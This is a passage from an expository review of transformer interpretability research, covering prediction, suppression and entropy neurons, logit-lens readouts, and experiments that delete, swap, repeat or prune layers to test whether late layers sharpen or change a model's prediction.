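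They also connect prediction neurons to the logit lens. The readout approaches the final output fastest where the density of these neurons is rising, and it converges more slowly in Phi-1, which has fewer of them than later Phi models. Comparisons between model families fit this pattern less well. By the ratios above, GPT-2 has a somewhat lower density than Pythia, yet its readouts converge more steeply. Because many things change with depth at once, a match between the two curves can't show that these neurons cause the convergence.

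In the last tenth of the network, prediction neurons become rarer but the readout keeps approaching the final output, sometimes faster than before. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence of a separate mechanism in the last layers. Suppression neurons are a natural candidate, but these layers also contain attention heads and many neurons of other types.

### Suppression can make a prediction less confident

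In the earlier example with logits of (3, 1.8, 0), suppressing the runner-up raised the top probability from 0.74 to 0.91. A neuron that lowers the top token's logit by 1 is also a suppression neuron, but it reduces the top probability to 0.51. Whether suppression sharpens a prediction depends on which tokens have the highest logits when the neuron fires, and the output weights don't contain that information.

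The activations that Gurnee and colleagues recorded suggest that suppression neurons act on likely tokens. These neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress, such as "1970" for a neuron that lowers years. We might expect the opposite if they mainly removed bad candidates. The researchers suspect that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain. They also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, and suggest that these work as an ensemble. Because the neurons' errors are partly independent, combining their signals gives a more reliable estimate of whether a year comes next.

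On that account, a year-suppressing neuron partly offsets the neurons that promote years, so the final output could be less confident, and perhaps better calibrated, than a readout taken before that neuron fires. Gurnee and colleagues also connect their suppression neurons to earlier reports of individual neurons and whole MLP layers that suppress the model's most likely token.

Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea on words ending in "-ing". They gave a model 24-token contexts, half of which ended in an "-ing" token, and recorded the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons at the second-to-last token. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of their inputs, to predict from these activations whether the next token would end in "-ing".

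Suppression neurons gave the best single-neuron probes, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any individual neuron and the model's average. This is consistent with the neurons acting as an ensemble, each with part of the evidence. The results also fit the finding about years, since a neuron that fires when its tokens are likely can predict them well even if it lowers their scores.

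The probe's advantage over the model is limited evidence of better prediction, because the probe was trained to make a single yes-or-no prediction, while the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose the model gives 10% to each of six "-ing" tokens and 40% to "the". Scoring the model by its top token counts this as a "no", even though the model gives the suffix a total probability of 60%. A probe trained on the same information could predict "yes".

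The experiment shows that the activations contain information about the suffix in a form that a linear classifier can use. Showing how the model uses that information would require changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. The experiment also covers only one suffix and 32 neurons, which were chosen because they fit the criteria and had high variance.

### Entropy neurons act through the final norm

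Some late neurons change the model's confidence while barely changing any particular token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Its weights had the 15th-largest norm in the model, but its effects on the logits had the lowest variance of any neuron's. Training had penalized large weights, so a neuron with weights this large was probably useful.

Researchers tested what they called an entropy neuron by fixing its activation at increasingly high values. The scaling factor in the final norm rose sharply, the logits shrank toward each other and the output's entropy increased, while the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same. A neuron one layer earlier, with output weights pointing in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886), had the reverse effect and made the output more confident. Raising the entropy neuron's activation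 sometimes lowered the entropy, though, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

These interventions used activations that the researchers chose. Stolfo and colleagues studied what entropy neurons do on ordinary text and which directions of the residual stream they write to. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix splits GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the unembedding responds to each. The response drops to nearly zero after about the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions form an effective null space. The output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely within it.

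The researchers then measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through the norm. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average, which is called mean ablation, and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss. This is the total effect, $\text{TE}$. They repeated the ablation with the norm's divisor frozen at its original value, which gives the direct effect, $\text{DE}$. The share of the effect that depends on the norm is

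$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

For example, if an ablation changes the loss by 0.10 normally and by 0.02 with the divisor frozen, the norm accounts for 80% of the effect.

The experiment measured the effects of six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, with and without the LayerNorm divisor frozen, on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons but a large one for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect, which remains when the divisor is frozen, was only a small fraction of the total. Across the layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output weights in the null space also had the most norm-dependent effects.

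LLaMA2 7B has a group of last-layer neurons with the same properties. Ablating them changed the entropy of the output but rarely its top token. Stolfo and colleagues found broadly consistent results in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

The kurtosis test can't identify entropy neurons. Kurtosis measures the shape of the distribution of a neuron's direct effects on the logits, and it is the same whether those effects are large or tiny. An entropy neuron could therefore have any kurtosis, and the value wouldn't show what the neuron mainly does.

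At least one strong entropy neuron works against sharpening by making the model's output less confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 inputs, each containing two copies of a different 100-token text. The model can predict most tokens in the second copy from the first, so its entropy and loss fall there. The researchers then kept individual entropy neurons from rising above their average activation in the first copy. For one neuron in the last layer, this cut the output's entropy by up to a further 70%.

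On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly expects "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron reduces the resulting loss. A logit-lens readout taken before the last layer omits this neuron, which on repeated text would by itself make the readout more confident than the final output. But two other entropy neurons had a slight effect in the opposite direction in the repeated-text experiment, so the group doesn't uniformly lower confidence.

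The neuron seems to respond to the repetition itself. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When the researchers disabled one such head by making it attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation dropped significantly. Disabling three such heads together brought the activation close to its level in the first copy of the repeated text. The control of confidence in late layers therefore depends on information that attention gathers earlier in the network.

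### Token-frequency neurons

When a model has little evidence about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in text overall. In Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, Stolfo and colleagues found that the model's output does move closer to the overall token frequencies as its entropy rises. They looked for neurons that control this, and found some that act along a single direction in the space of logits:

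$$v_{\text{freq},i} = \log p_i - \text{mean}_j(\log p_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training data. Adding a positive multiple of this vector to the logits favors common tokens, and adding a negative multiple favors rare ones. To test whether a neuron works this way, the researchers ablated it and then restored the logits' original component along $v_{\text{freq}}$. If restoring that component undoes much of the damage, the neuron's effect depends on token frequency. They highlight five such neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M, and found others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

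One of the five neurons moves the output closer to the overall token frequencies and makes the model less confident. Its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true frequencies.

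Such a neuron shifts the logits of tokens across the vocabulary by different amounts, so the kurtosis test may well miss it too. Unlike an entropy neuron, it acts on the logits directly and changes both their order and their spread. If it fires after the layer a lens decodes, the readout will probably favor the wrong tokens and have the wrong confidence.

### What a count of neurons leaves out

A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 adds as much to a count of neurons as one that fires on every second token. Suppose a layer has 40 suppression neurons that each fire on one token in 10,000, and 10 prediction neurons that each fire on one token in 10. Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons by four to one, but an average of one prediction neuron is active per token, compared with 0.004 suppression neurons. How strongly a neuron fires also matters, because its effect on the logits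 is proportional to its activation.

Lad and colleagues find that the norm of the MLP's output rises toward the final layers in all 16 models, so late MLPs do write a lot to the residual stream. This is only partial evidence on strength, because the norm measures everything the MLP writes, including the output of entropy neurons and of neurons that promote tokens. It also has to be compared with the length of the residual stream, since the final normalization layer divides by that length.

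A more direct measurement would record each neuron's activation on real text, multiply it by the neuron's output weights and add up the results for each type of neuron. Researchers could then calculate how much the last layers suppress the logits of the leading token and of its rivals, which is closer to what someone interpreting a readout needs to know.

The test also doesn't measure whether the affected tokens are related. A neuron that lowers the logits of 350 unrelated tokens has the same kurtosis as one that lowers the logits of 350 tokens for years. Gurnee and colleagues used automated spelling and grammar tests to look for shared properties, but only in their universal neurons, which fire on the same inputs across models with different random starting weights. In one GPT-2 Medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons were universal, and almost all of those in later layers were prediction,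 suppression or partition neurons. The counts by depth, however, cover every neuron and use only the shape of the distribution.

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding applies a logit lens to the neuron, so representation drift can hide the neuron's role. A neuron in layer 10 may write its prediction in a direction that later layers convert into token scores, and the test would not detect it. Prediction neurons may therefore seem to begin at the midpoint partly because the network starts using the unembedding's directions there. After the last layer, no further layers can convert the output, and the only approximation is treating the norm as fixed. The rise in suppression neurons at the very end is therefore better supported than the appearance of prediction neurons at the midpoint.

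Single neurons may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that they are for most of a network's behavior, because only a small share of neurons are universal. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), however, finds that explanations built from MLP neurons can be about as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break activations into more interpretable parts. But that work selects neurons by their activations and gradients on particular inputs, so its results don't show that labels based only on weights are reliable.

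Counts of MLP neurons also leave out attention heads. For example, copy-suppression heads in late layers lower the score of a token that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text.

### Gated neurons have no fixed sign

GPT-2 and Pythia neurons apply the GELU function to their input. Its output can be large and positive but never falls below about −0.17, so a suppression neuron in these models nearly always suppresses or does nothing. But even small negative values may matter. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, removing the negative inputs to a small group of neurons mainly harmed grammar, while a control ablation left grammar largely intact.

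Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers together:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the normalized residual-stream vector, and SiLU is a function similar to GELU. The second factor can be strongly negative, and if so the activation can be too. The neuron then adds its output weights with the opposite sign, and promotes the tokens that it would otherwise suppress. Take a neuron that lowers the logits of years by 0.5 for each unit of activation:

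| $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ | $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ | Activation | Effect on the logits of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 | −2.6 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 | +2.6 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

If we flip the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, the two changes cancel and the neuron computes the same function. But the skew of its effects changes sign, so a neuron that was labeled a suppression neuron is now labeled a prediction neuron. The label is therefore a matter of convention unless we also know which sign the activation usually has.

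Training normally starts from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and standard optimizers treat the two signs alike. Each gated neuron is therefore equally likely to end up in either of its two equivalent forms. In a count based on weights, half of the high-kurtosis neurons in any layer should on average have positive skew and half negative, regardless of what the layer does. If a layer has 400 of them, 200 should have positive skew, give or take about 10.

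Of the 16 models Lad and colleagues examined, the five Llama and Qwen models have gated MLPs. Kurtosis doesn't depend on sign, so the total number of high-kurtosis neurons at each depth is still meaningful in these models. But the division into prediction and suppression neurons isn't meaningful, so an excess of suppression neurons would need to be confirmed from activations. This problem doesn't affect the results for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, which have ungated MLPs.

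*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, which does not change when both vectors are flipped. In 12 gated models, the median similarity is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. When the two vectors point in opposite directions and the gate is open, the neuron pushes the residual stream's component along $w_{\text{in}}$ toward zero, whether that component was positive or negative. Late gated neurons thus tend to remove what they detect, which fits the idea that residual sharpening removes leftover features.

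Neurons can also remove directions that don't correspond to any token, and not only in late layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, nearly all the neurons that fire most often have input and output weights that point in almost opposite directions, and that most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network.

### Looped models

In an ordinary model, the last layers both end the computation and come just before the unembedding, so it is hard to tell which of these facts explains the suppression neurons. Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, partly separate the two. Many also have a prelude that runs once before the loop and a coda that runs once after it.

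Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) applied the prediction and suppression test to several of these models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In most of the models, both types of neuron tend to be in the coda. The looped block does much of the computation but contains few of these neurons, which suggests that they are part of the step that turns a finished internal state into token scores.

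The coda can be a tiny part of the computation. A looped version of Llama 3.2 1B has four prelude layers, six looped layers and four coda layers. With 32 loops, it runs 200 layers, of which the coda is the last 2%. A readout from inside the loop leaves out everything the coda does, even if it comes from the final pass. However, this model was converted from an ordinary Llama and may have inherited the location of its neurons, so models trained with loops from the start provide stronger evidence.

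Ouro is the exception. It is a looped model with no prelude or coda, so its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the loop and run on every pass. Blayney and colleagues connect this to their logit-lens results. In later passes, the first layers seem to move the residual stream out of a form that the unembedding can decode, and the last layers move it back.

Blayney and colleagues point out that counts of these neurons can't change from one pass to the next, because the weights are the same on every pass. Whether a neuron in Ouro suppresses the same tokens on the first pass as on the fourth depends on its activations.

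## Evidence from deleting, swapping and repeating layers

A neuron's output weights determine which tokens it can suppress, but they don't show how the model's output would change without it. Researchers can measure a whole layer's effect by deleting it, moving it or running it twice. Lad and colleagues tried both deleting and repeating layers. If the last layers only sharpen an existing prediction, deleting one should flatten the next-token distribution without changing the top token, and running one twice should concentrate it further.

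### Deleting one layer or swapping two

The first version of their paper, from 2024, covers 11 models: four from the GPT-2 family, four from Pythia and three from Phi. These models have 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The 2025 revision adds five Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models and the repetition experiment. The main deletion and swapping results cover only the GPT-2 and Pythia models.

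The researchers ran these models on a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They deleted a layer by setting its output to zero (zero-ablation), so the next layer received the residual stream unchanged. They swapped two neighboring layers by running layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. They compared the new output with the original by KL divergence, change in entropy and how often the top token stayed the same.

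For most layers, the top token stayed the same at 72% to 95% of positions. This figure, which the paper calls retained accuracy, measures agreement with the unmodified model, so some of the changes may correct errors. A layer that only rescaled the logits would leave every top token the same, so a typical layer does more than that. However, some of the changes probably occurred where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and the range includes middle layers as well as late ones.

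The first layer was critical in every model. Deleting or swapping it gave outputs with very high entropy. Lad and colleagues conclude that it works like an extension of the embedding.

Swapping the last two layers was about as damaging in Pythia, while GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. Each layer adds its output to the stream and the order of addition doesn't matter, so a swap can do harm only by giving the two layers different inputs. In Pythia, at least one of the last two layers must depend heavily on its usual input. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last layer just makes a finished prediction more definite. Lad and colleagues couldn't determine why the two model families differ. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and may encourage redundancy, and each of its layers has fewer parameters. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel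 instead of one after the other.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. In the first version's analysis of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, MLPs past the midpoint wrote much the same vector after a swap as before it, and this vector was nearly perpendicular to what the neighboring MLP wrote. These MLPs seem to tolerate swapping because their outputs depend little on order, rather than because neighboring MLPs are redundant.

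### Running late layers twice

To test repetition, Lad and colleagues ran each of five consecutive layers twice in a row (5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on). Repeating late layers lowered the output's entropy, and repeats at about 80% to 90% of the model's depth improved scores on some benchmarks. Repetition is the most direct test of residual sharpening because it adds late processing without removing anything.

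But lower entropy doesn't show that the layers were refining an existing prediction. Suppose the logits before a late block are (2, 1.5, 0) and the block adds 2 to the second one. The second token becomes the top prediction, with a probability of 0.80. If the block is repeated and adds the same amount again, that probability rises to 0.97 (ignoring the norm). Repeating a block can lower the entropy whether the block suppresses rivals, promotes the leading token or changes the prediction, as long as both runs push the logits in the same direction.

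The second run could also have changed only the scale of the logits, by turning the vector away from directions that don't affect them. General damage to the model is a less likely cause, since breaking the first layer made the output flatter.

The benchmark gains are harder to explain by a change of scale. Rescaling doesn't reorder the tokens, so it can't improve accuracy on questions with one-token answers. It can affect longer answers, because benchmarks often compare their summed log-probabilities. A real gain on one-token answers would mean that the repeated layers reorder the candidates, perhaps by suppressing wrong ones or bringing in more evidence. A scan over many positions and benchmarks will also produce some gains by chance.

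Other researchers found that repetition works best nearer the middle of the model. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns. They ran each possible block of consecutive layers three times, and this always lowered accuracy, in some cases nearly to chance. They attribute the drop to the layers receiving inputs unlike their usual ones. When they averaged the repeated states with the original one, accuracy rose from 68.75% to 69.53% for the best block, while random noise of the same size gave 68.51%. The gain is smaller than the standard error of 1.3 points, and they picked the block on the same benchmark. In the other models they tested, the best blocks were also at roughly 40% to 60% of depth.

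Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, report similar results for a wider range of models. Plain repetition nearly always hurt, and with six passes it cut average accuracy over 16 tasks by 17.7 points. They did better with damped passes, in which each of $K$ passes moves the vector only part of the way:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(g(x_k) - x_k\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the repeated block, and the $K$ small steps add up to roughly one ordinary pass. A variant of this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, by 2.6 points. It worked best on blocks about 45% to 60% of the way through the model. Chen and colleagues suspect that late layers are too specialized to repeat.

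These experiments don't directly contradict the late gains that Lad and colleagues found, because running a block three times is a bigger change than running each layer twice, and damping replaces the original step instead of adding to it. But the experiments make it less likely that extra late processing helps models in general. The effect of repeating layers also depends on how a model was trained. According to *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating a four-layer block in the middle rarely helps an ordinary model, but it can as much as double accuracy on a word-copying task in models whose developers added layers gradually during training.

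### How much the last layers write

Lad and colleagues found that MLP output norms peak in the final layers. Deleting only the MLPs in those layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B also changed the output more. However, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth too.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, corrected for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They mostly used 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and measured each layer's output relative to the stream it receives:

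$$\frac{\lVert h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. The late rise is evidence for a short final stage that differs from the layers before it, because growth in the residual stream's norm alone doesn't explain it. Qwen 3 models follow the pattern less closely. Late layers contribute more steadily in the 14B model, and the 32B model uses all its layers, the late ones more than the early ones.

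Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream. It is negative when a layer removes what is already in the stream and positive when the layer strengthens it. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the first half, apart from the first few, mostly remove existing content, while layers in the second half mostly strengthen it. This is compatible with residual sharpening, in which late layers remove leftover features, because the cosine describes the whole vector, and a layer can strengthen most of the vector while still lowering the logits of a few tokens.

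### What the rest of the model takes from a late layer

Csordás and colleagues next skipped one layer at a time and measured the relative change in what each later layer wrote. They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, so a low value means that no token in the sample was much affected. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers thus seem to contribute separately to the current prediction and build little on one another.

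A variant of the test skipped the layer only up to a random position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half of the network barely affected those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The instruction-tuned version of the model also showed this contrast between the two halves.

The measure of output change is the Euclidean distance between the two probability vectors, so it doesn't separate changes in confidence from changes in the top token. For example, a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) gives a distance of 0.42 although the top token stays the same. Taking the maximum also lets one strongly affected token make a layer look important. Late layers could score highly whether they sharpen answers or change them.

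Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues helps show how much information later attention still brings in from other positions, which no lens can recover. They replaced the vector at one position and layer with an average vector, which erases whatever later layers could have read there. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, every token of the problem mattered until about the middle of the network, and erasing it after that had little effect. The results were less clear for a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, but erasing tokens in the second half of the network again had little effect.

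If this holds generally, the model has collected most of the necessary information by the midpoint. An ideal lens would then have little missing information to average over in the last layers, and a late drop in entropy would come mostly from processing at the position itself. But the evidence is only a few individual prompts, and the Qwen 3 models kept using the tokens for more layers than Llama did.

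Csordás and colleagues compared math problems of different difficulty levels and factual questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 examples for each level and each number of hops. Harder problems didn't shift computation toward later layers, as they might have if the late layers carried out extra steps of reasoning. They also trained linear maps between the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, and found that layers at the same fraction of depth matched best. This supports comparing models by relative depth instead of by layer number.

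*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms that Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions tuned for instructions or reasoning, underuse their later layers. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, repeated the skipping test on seven families of protein models, some of which learn to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation, so the pattern is not specific to text or to next-token prediction. In the ESM3 family, however, the weakest effects came mainly from the earliest layers.

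### Removing many layers at once

Pruning researchers remove whole layers to reduce the compute that models need, and their results show which abilities depend on late layers. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, mostly removing layers in pairs. Each model had between three and five critical pairs, where removing just that pair more than doubled the perplexity. (Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits.) The critical pairs were usually the first ones in the model.

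In a further comparison, they removed a quarter of the layers in two ways. ShortGPT, an existing method, removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input, which in these models are deep ones. Their own search removes the layers that perplexity depends on least, which include many in the middle. In both cases, a linear map fitted to the model's activations stands in for the missing layers. They measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge with four answer options:

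| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| | 8 of 32, deep | 39.4 | 67.1% |
| | 8 of 32, chosen by perplexity | 22.6 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 15.0 | 80.8% |
| | 10 of 40, deep | 48.2 | 68.4% |
| | 10 of 40, chosen by perplexity | 21.9 | 24.7% |

Removing deep layers from Llama raised its log loss by 1.5 bits per token but lowered its MMLU accuracy by only 1.3 points. Removing middle layers instead raised the loss by half as much but reduced MMLU accuracy to nearly the 25% expected from guessing. This is roughly what we would expect if middle layers compute the answer and deep layers adjust the output distribution around it.

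However, Qwen lost 12 points on MMLU without its deep layers, and Llama's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 79.7% to 59.3%. MMLU is a lenient test, since the model only has to rank four letters. ShortGPT probably keeps the very last layers, because they change the residual stream more than the layers before them, so the comparison is better evidence about the late middle of the network than about its end.

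Fine-tuning doesn't easily repair the losses in tasks that require writing out a solution. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined models trained on nearly 100 billion tokens after pruning and still found deficits in reasoning and arithmetic. If the missing layers had only adjusted confidence, we would expect that much training to make up for them.

The layers that look redundant in a given model also aren't fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that the choice of layers depends much more on the sample text and settings used to score them than on the search algorithm. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that redundancy also varies with a model's architecture. A claim that late layers are dispensable therefore needs to specify the model and the task.

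### Why tolerance of deletion is hard to interpret

A model may keep its prediction after losing a layer because the layer did little, or because later layers compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this compensation, called self-repair, by removing individual attention heads. They found it in several model families on text like the models' training data. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect.

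One mechanism is the final norm. In the earlier example, a vector has 3 useful units and 4 that the unembedding ignores, so its useful part is 0.6 after normalization. If a head supplied 1 unit of each, removing it would reduce the useful part to 0.4 if the divisor stayed at 5. But the remaining vector has a length of only about 3.6, so the useful part is 0.55. The norm makes up about three-quarters of the loss without any later layer reacting.

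Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes and cancel less when the head is deleted, which they call anti-erasure. Late layers that remove features can therefore make earlier parts of the network look less important than they are.

Zero-ablation, by contrast, tends to exaggerate a layer's contribution. Suppose a layer always adds about 10 units in one direction, and varies by 1 unit depending on the text. Only the variation carries information about the text, but zero-ablation also removes the constant part, which later layers may depend on. If they do, some of the damage comes from giving them unfamiliar inputs rather than from losing information. Mean ablation would keep the constant part, but Lad and colleagues used zero-ablation so that deletions would be comparable with swaps. Because self-repair hides a layer's contribution and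 unfamiliar inputs exaggerate it, the 72% to 95% agreement could make layers seem either less or more important than they are.

Neighboring layers can also compensate for each other. Su and colleagues found that, excluding the critical ones, removing two nearby pairs of layers together usually does more damage than the sum of removing each pair alone. This extra damage fades as the distance between the pairs grows, with a typical range of 3 to 6 layers. It remained when they replaced the removed layers with their average output, and the amount that later layers restored barely predicted it. In two of the four models, they found clear evidence that the extra damage is larger when the layers compute similar things. Deleting one layer at a time therefore understates what a group of late layers does together, and a lens leaves out the whole group.

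Self-repair also makes it harder to compare deletions at different depths. Many later layers can compensate for a missing middle layer, but only the final norm can compensate for a missing last layer. A model would therefore tend to be more sensitive to deletions near the end even if every layer contributed equally, which makes this sensitivity alone weak evidence for a special last stage.

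## Evidence on whether late layers change the answer

The deletion experiments don't settle whether the last layers ever change an answer. Under a strong version of the sharpening account, late layers add no new content. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a paper on adding random embeddings to a model's input, assumes this. It omits the last two layers from its attention heatmaps on the grounds that late layers act as a gradual linear readout and don't transform the representation.

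### What would count as new content

"New content" could mean several things, and the claim may be true on one definition and false on another.

A late layer could change the top token, so that the final output has a different top token from the readout. This is easy to check, but the result depends on the lens, because representation drift can make a logit lens rank the wrong token first.

A late layer could also choose among candidates that were already present in earlier layers. Suppose the readout at layer 20 ranks the letters A, B, C and D highest, with nearly equal probabilities, and the final output is clearly B. If B happened to lead slightly at layer 20, a check on the top token would miss the later choice.

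"New content" could also mean information that no decoder can recover from the earlier vector. If the decoder can be any function, almost nothing would count as new except what attention brings in from other positions. The definition is useful only if the decoder is restricted, for example to linear functions, and the result then depends on the restriction. Some experiments avoid this problem by changing an internal vector and observing the model's output.

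### How early the top token settles

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) provided the early evidence for settling in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They defined a saturation event as the point where the model's final top token reaches first place in the readout and stays there through the last layer, and they located this point in 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text. In a 24-layer GPT-2, only about 12% of examples had saturated by layer 12 and 42% by layer 21, while 34% saturated only at the last layer. A 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia settled earlier, with 15% of examples saturating only at the last layer.

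The top token often settles before the final layer, but in this GPT-2 model it settled in the last three layers more often than in all earlier layers combined. Geva and colleagues decoded with the model's own unembedding, so drift may have made some predictions seem to settle later than they did.

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) found that after the top token settles in GPT-2 XL, the second-place token tends to settle next, then the third, and so on to the fifth. They propose that the model works through a series of separate tasks, one for each rank, and switches to the next when a token settles.

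Part of this order follows from the definition. If the first and second tokens swap places, neither rank has settled yet, whereas a swap between the second and third leaves the first rank unchanged. The second rank can therefore settle before the first only in unusual cases, such as when the first and third tokens swap places. Lioubashevski and colleagues also found the order, up to the fourth token, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. They take this as a sign that the order comes from the architecture, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the definition makes this order more likely.

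One experiment tested the idea of a switch by moving vectors between positions. In one example, the model predicts "artist" after two different words in the same text, but the prediction settles at layer 25 for the first word and at layer 40 for the second. The experiment put the output of layer 25 at the first word into layer 26 at the second. Across 200 such pairs, the top token then usually settled at the layer that received the vector. This almost never happened when the vector came from before the settling point.

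This is good evidence that later layers tend to preserve a settled answer. It is weaker evidence for a separate switch, because "artist" already ranked first in the transplanted vector and the later layers only had to preserve that ranking.

The experiments also exclude the cases that matter most for the strong claim. Lioubashevski and colleagues used only tokens whose top prediction had settled by 85% of the model's depth, or layer 40 of 48, to leave enough later layers to study. (Their example of the order falls outside this limit, since "toy" settles at layer 44, "ball" at 45 and "ribbon" at 46.) Their results therefore show what late layers do once the answer is fixed, but not how often it is fixed by then.

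Changes in the lower ranks can affect confidence even after the top token has settled, and they seem to matter for accuracy too. When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if that second token had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if the last layer determined it. Late-settling cases may be harder, so the difference doesn't show that the last layer ranks tokens poorly.

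### A steering test without a lens

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, added vectors to the residual stream to test when an answer forms. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B 144 prompts about which month comes a given number of months after another.

To change the question, the researchers added the difference between the starting month's average vector and another month's at the starting month's position, for example to turn March into May. They also changed the answer directly by adding, at the last position, the difference between the average vectors for prompts that led to different predictions. They measured how far each intervention moved the logits toward the new answer.

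Changing the question had most of its effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the answer had most of its effect in the last third. This suggests that the last position has received the information it uses from the starting month by about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Changing the number of months instead gave the same result.

The result shows that the late layers don't restore the original answer when steering pushes the last position's vector toward another one in the final third of the layers. It doesn't establish whether the original answer was already settled by that point, because steering could work either by replacing a settled answer or by influencing one that was still undetermined.

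### An account with three phases

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) argue in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that late layers write out a token that earlier layers have already chosen. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In each lens, they found the residual stream directions that the trained matrix corrects most, and measured how closely these directions match between neighboring layers.

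The match improves over about the first 20% of the layers, stays high for the next 59%, and declines over the last 21%. Lombardo and colleagues interpret these as three phases, in which the model collects candidates, raises one above the others, and then writes it into directions the unembedding can decode. In the last phase, each layer's output grows up to tenfold in length and, in most models, is concentrated in fewer directions. MLPs contribute more of this output than attention does.

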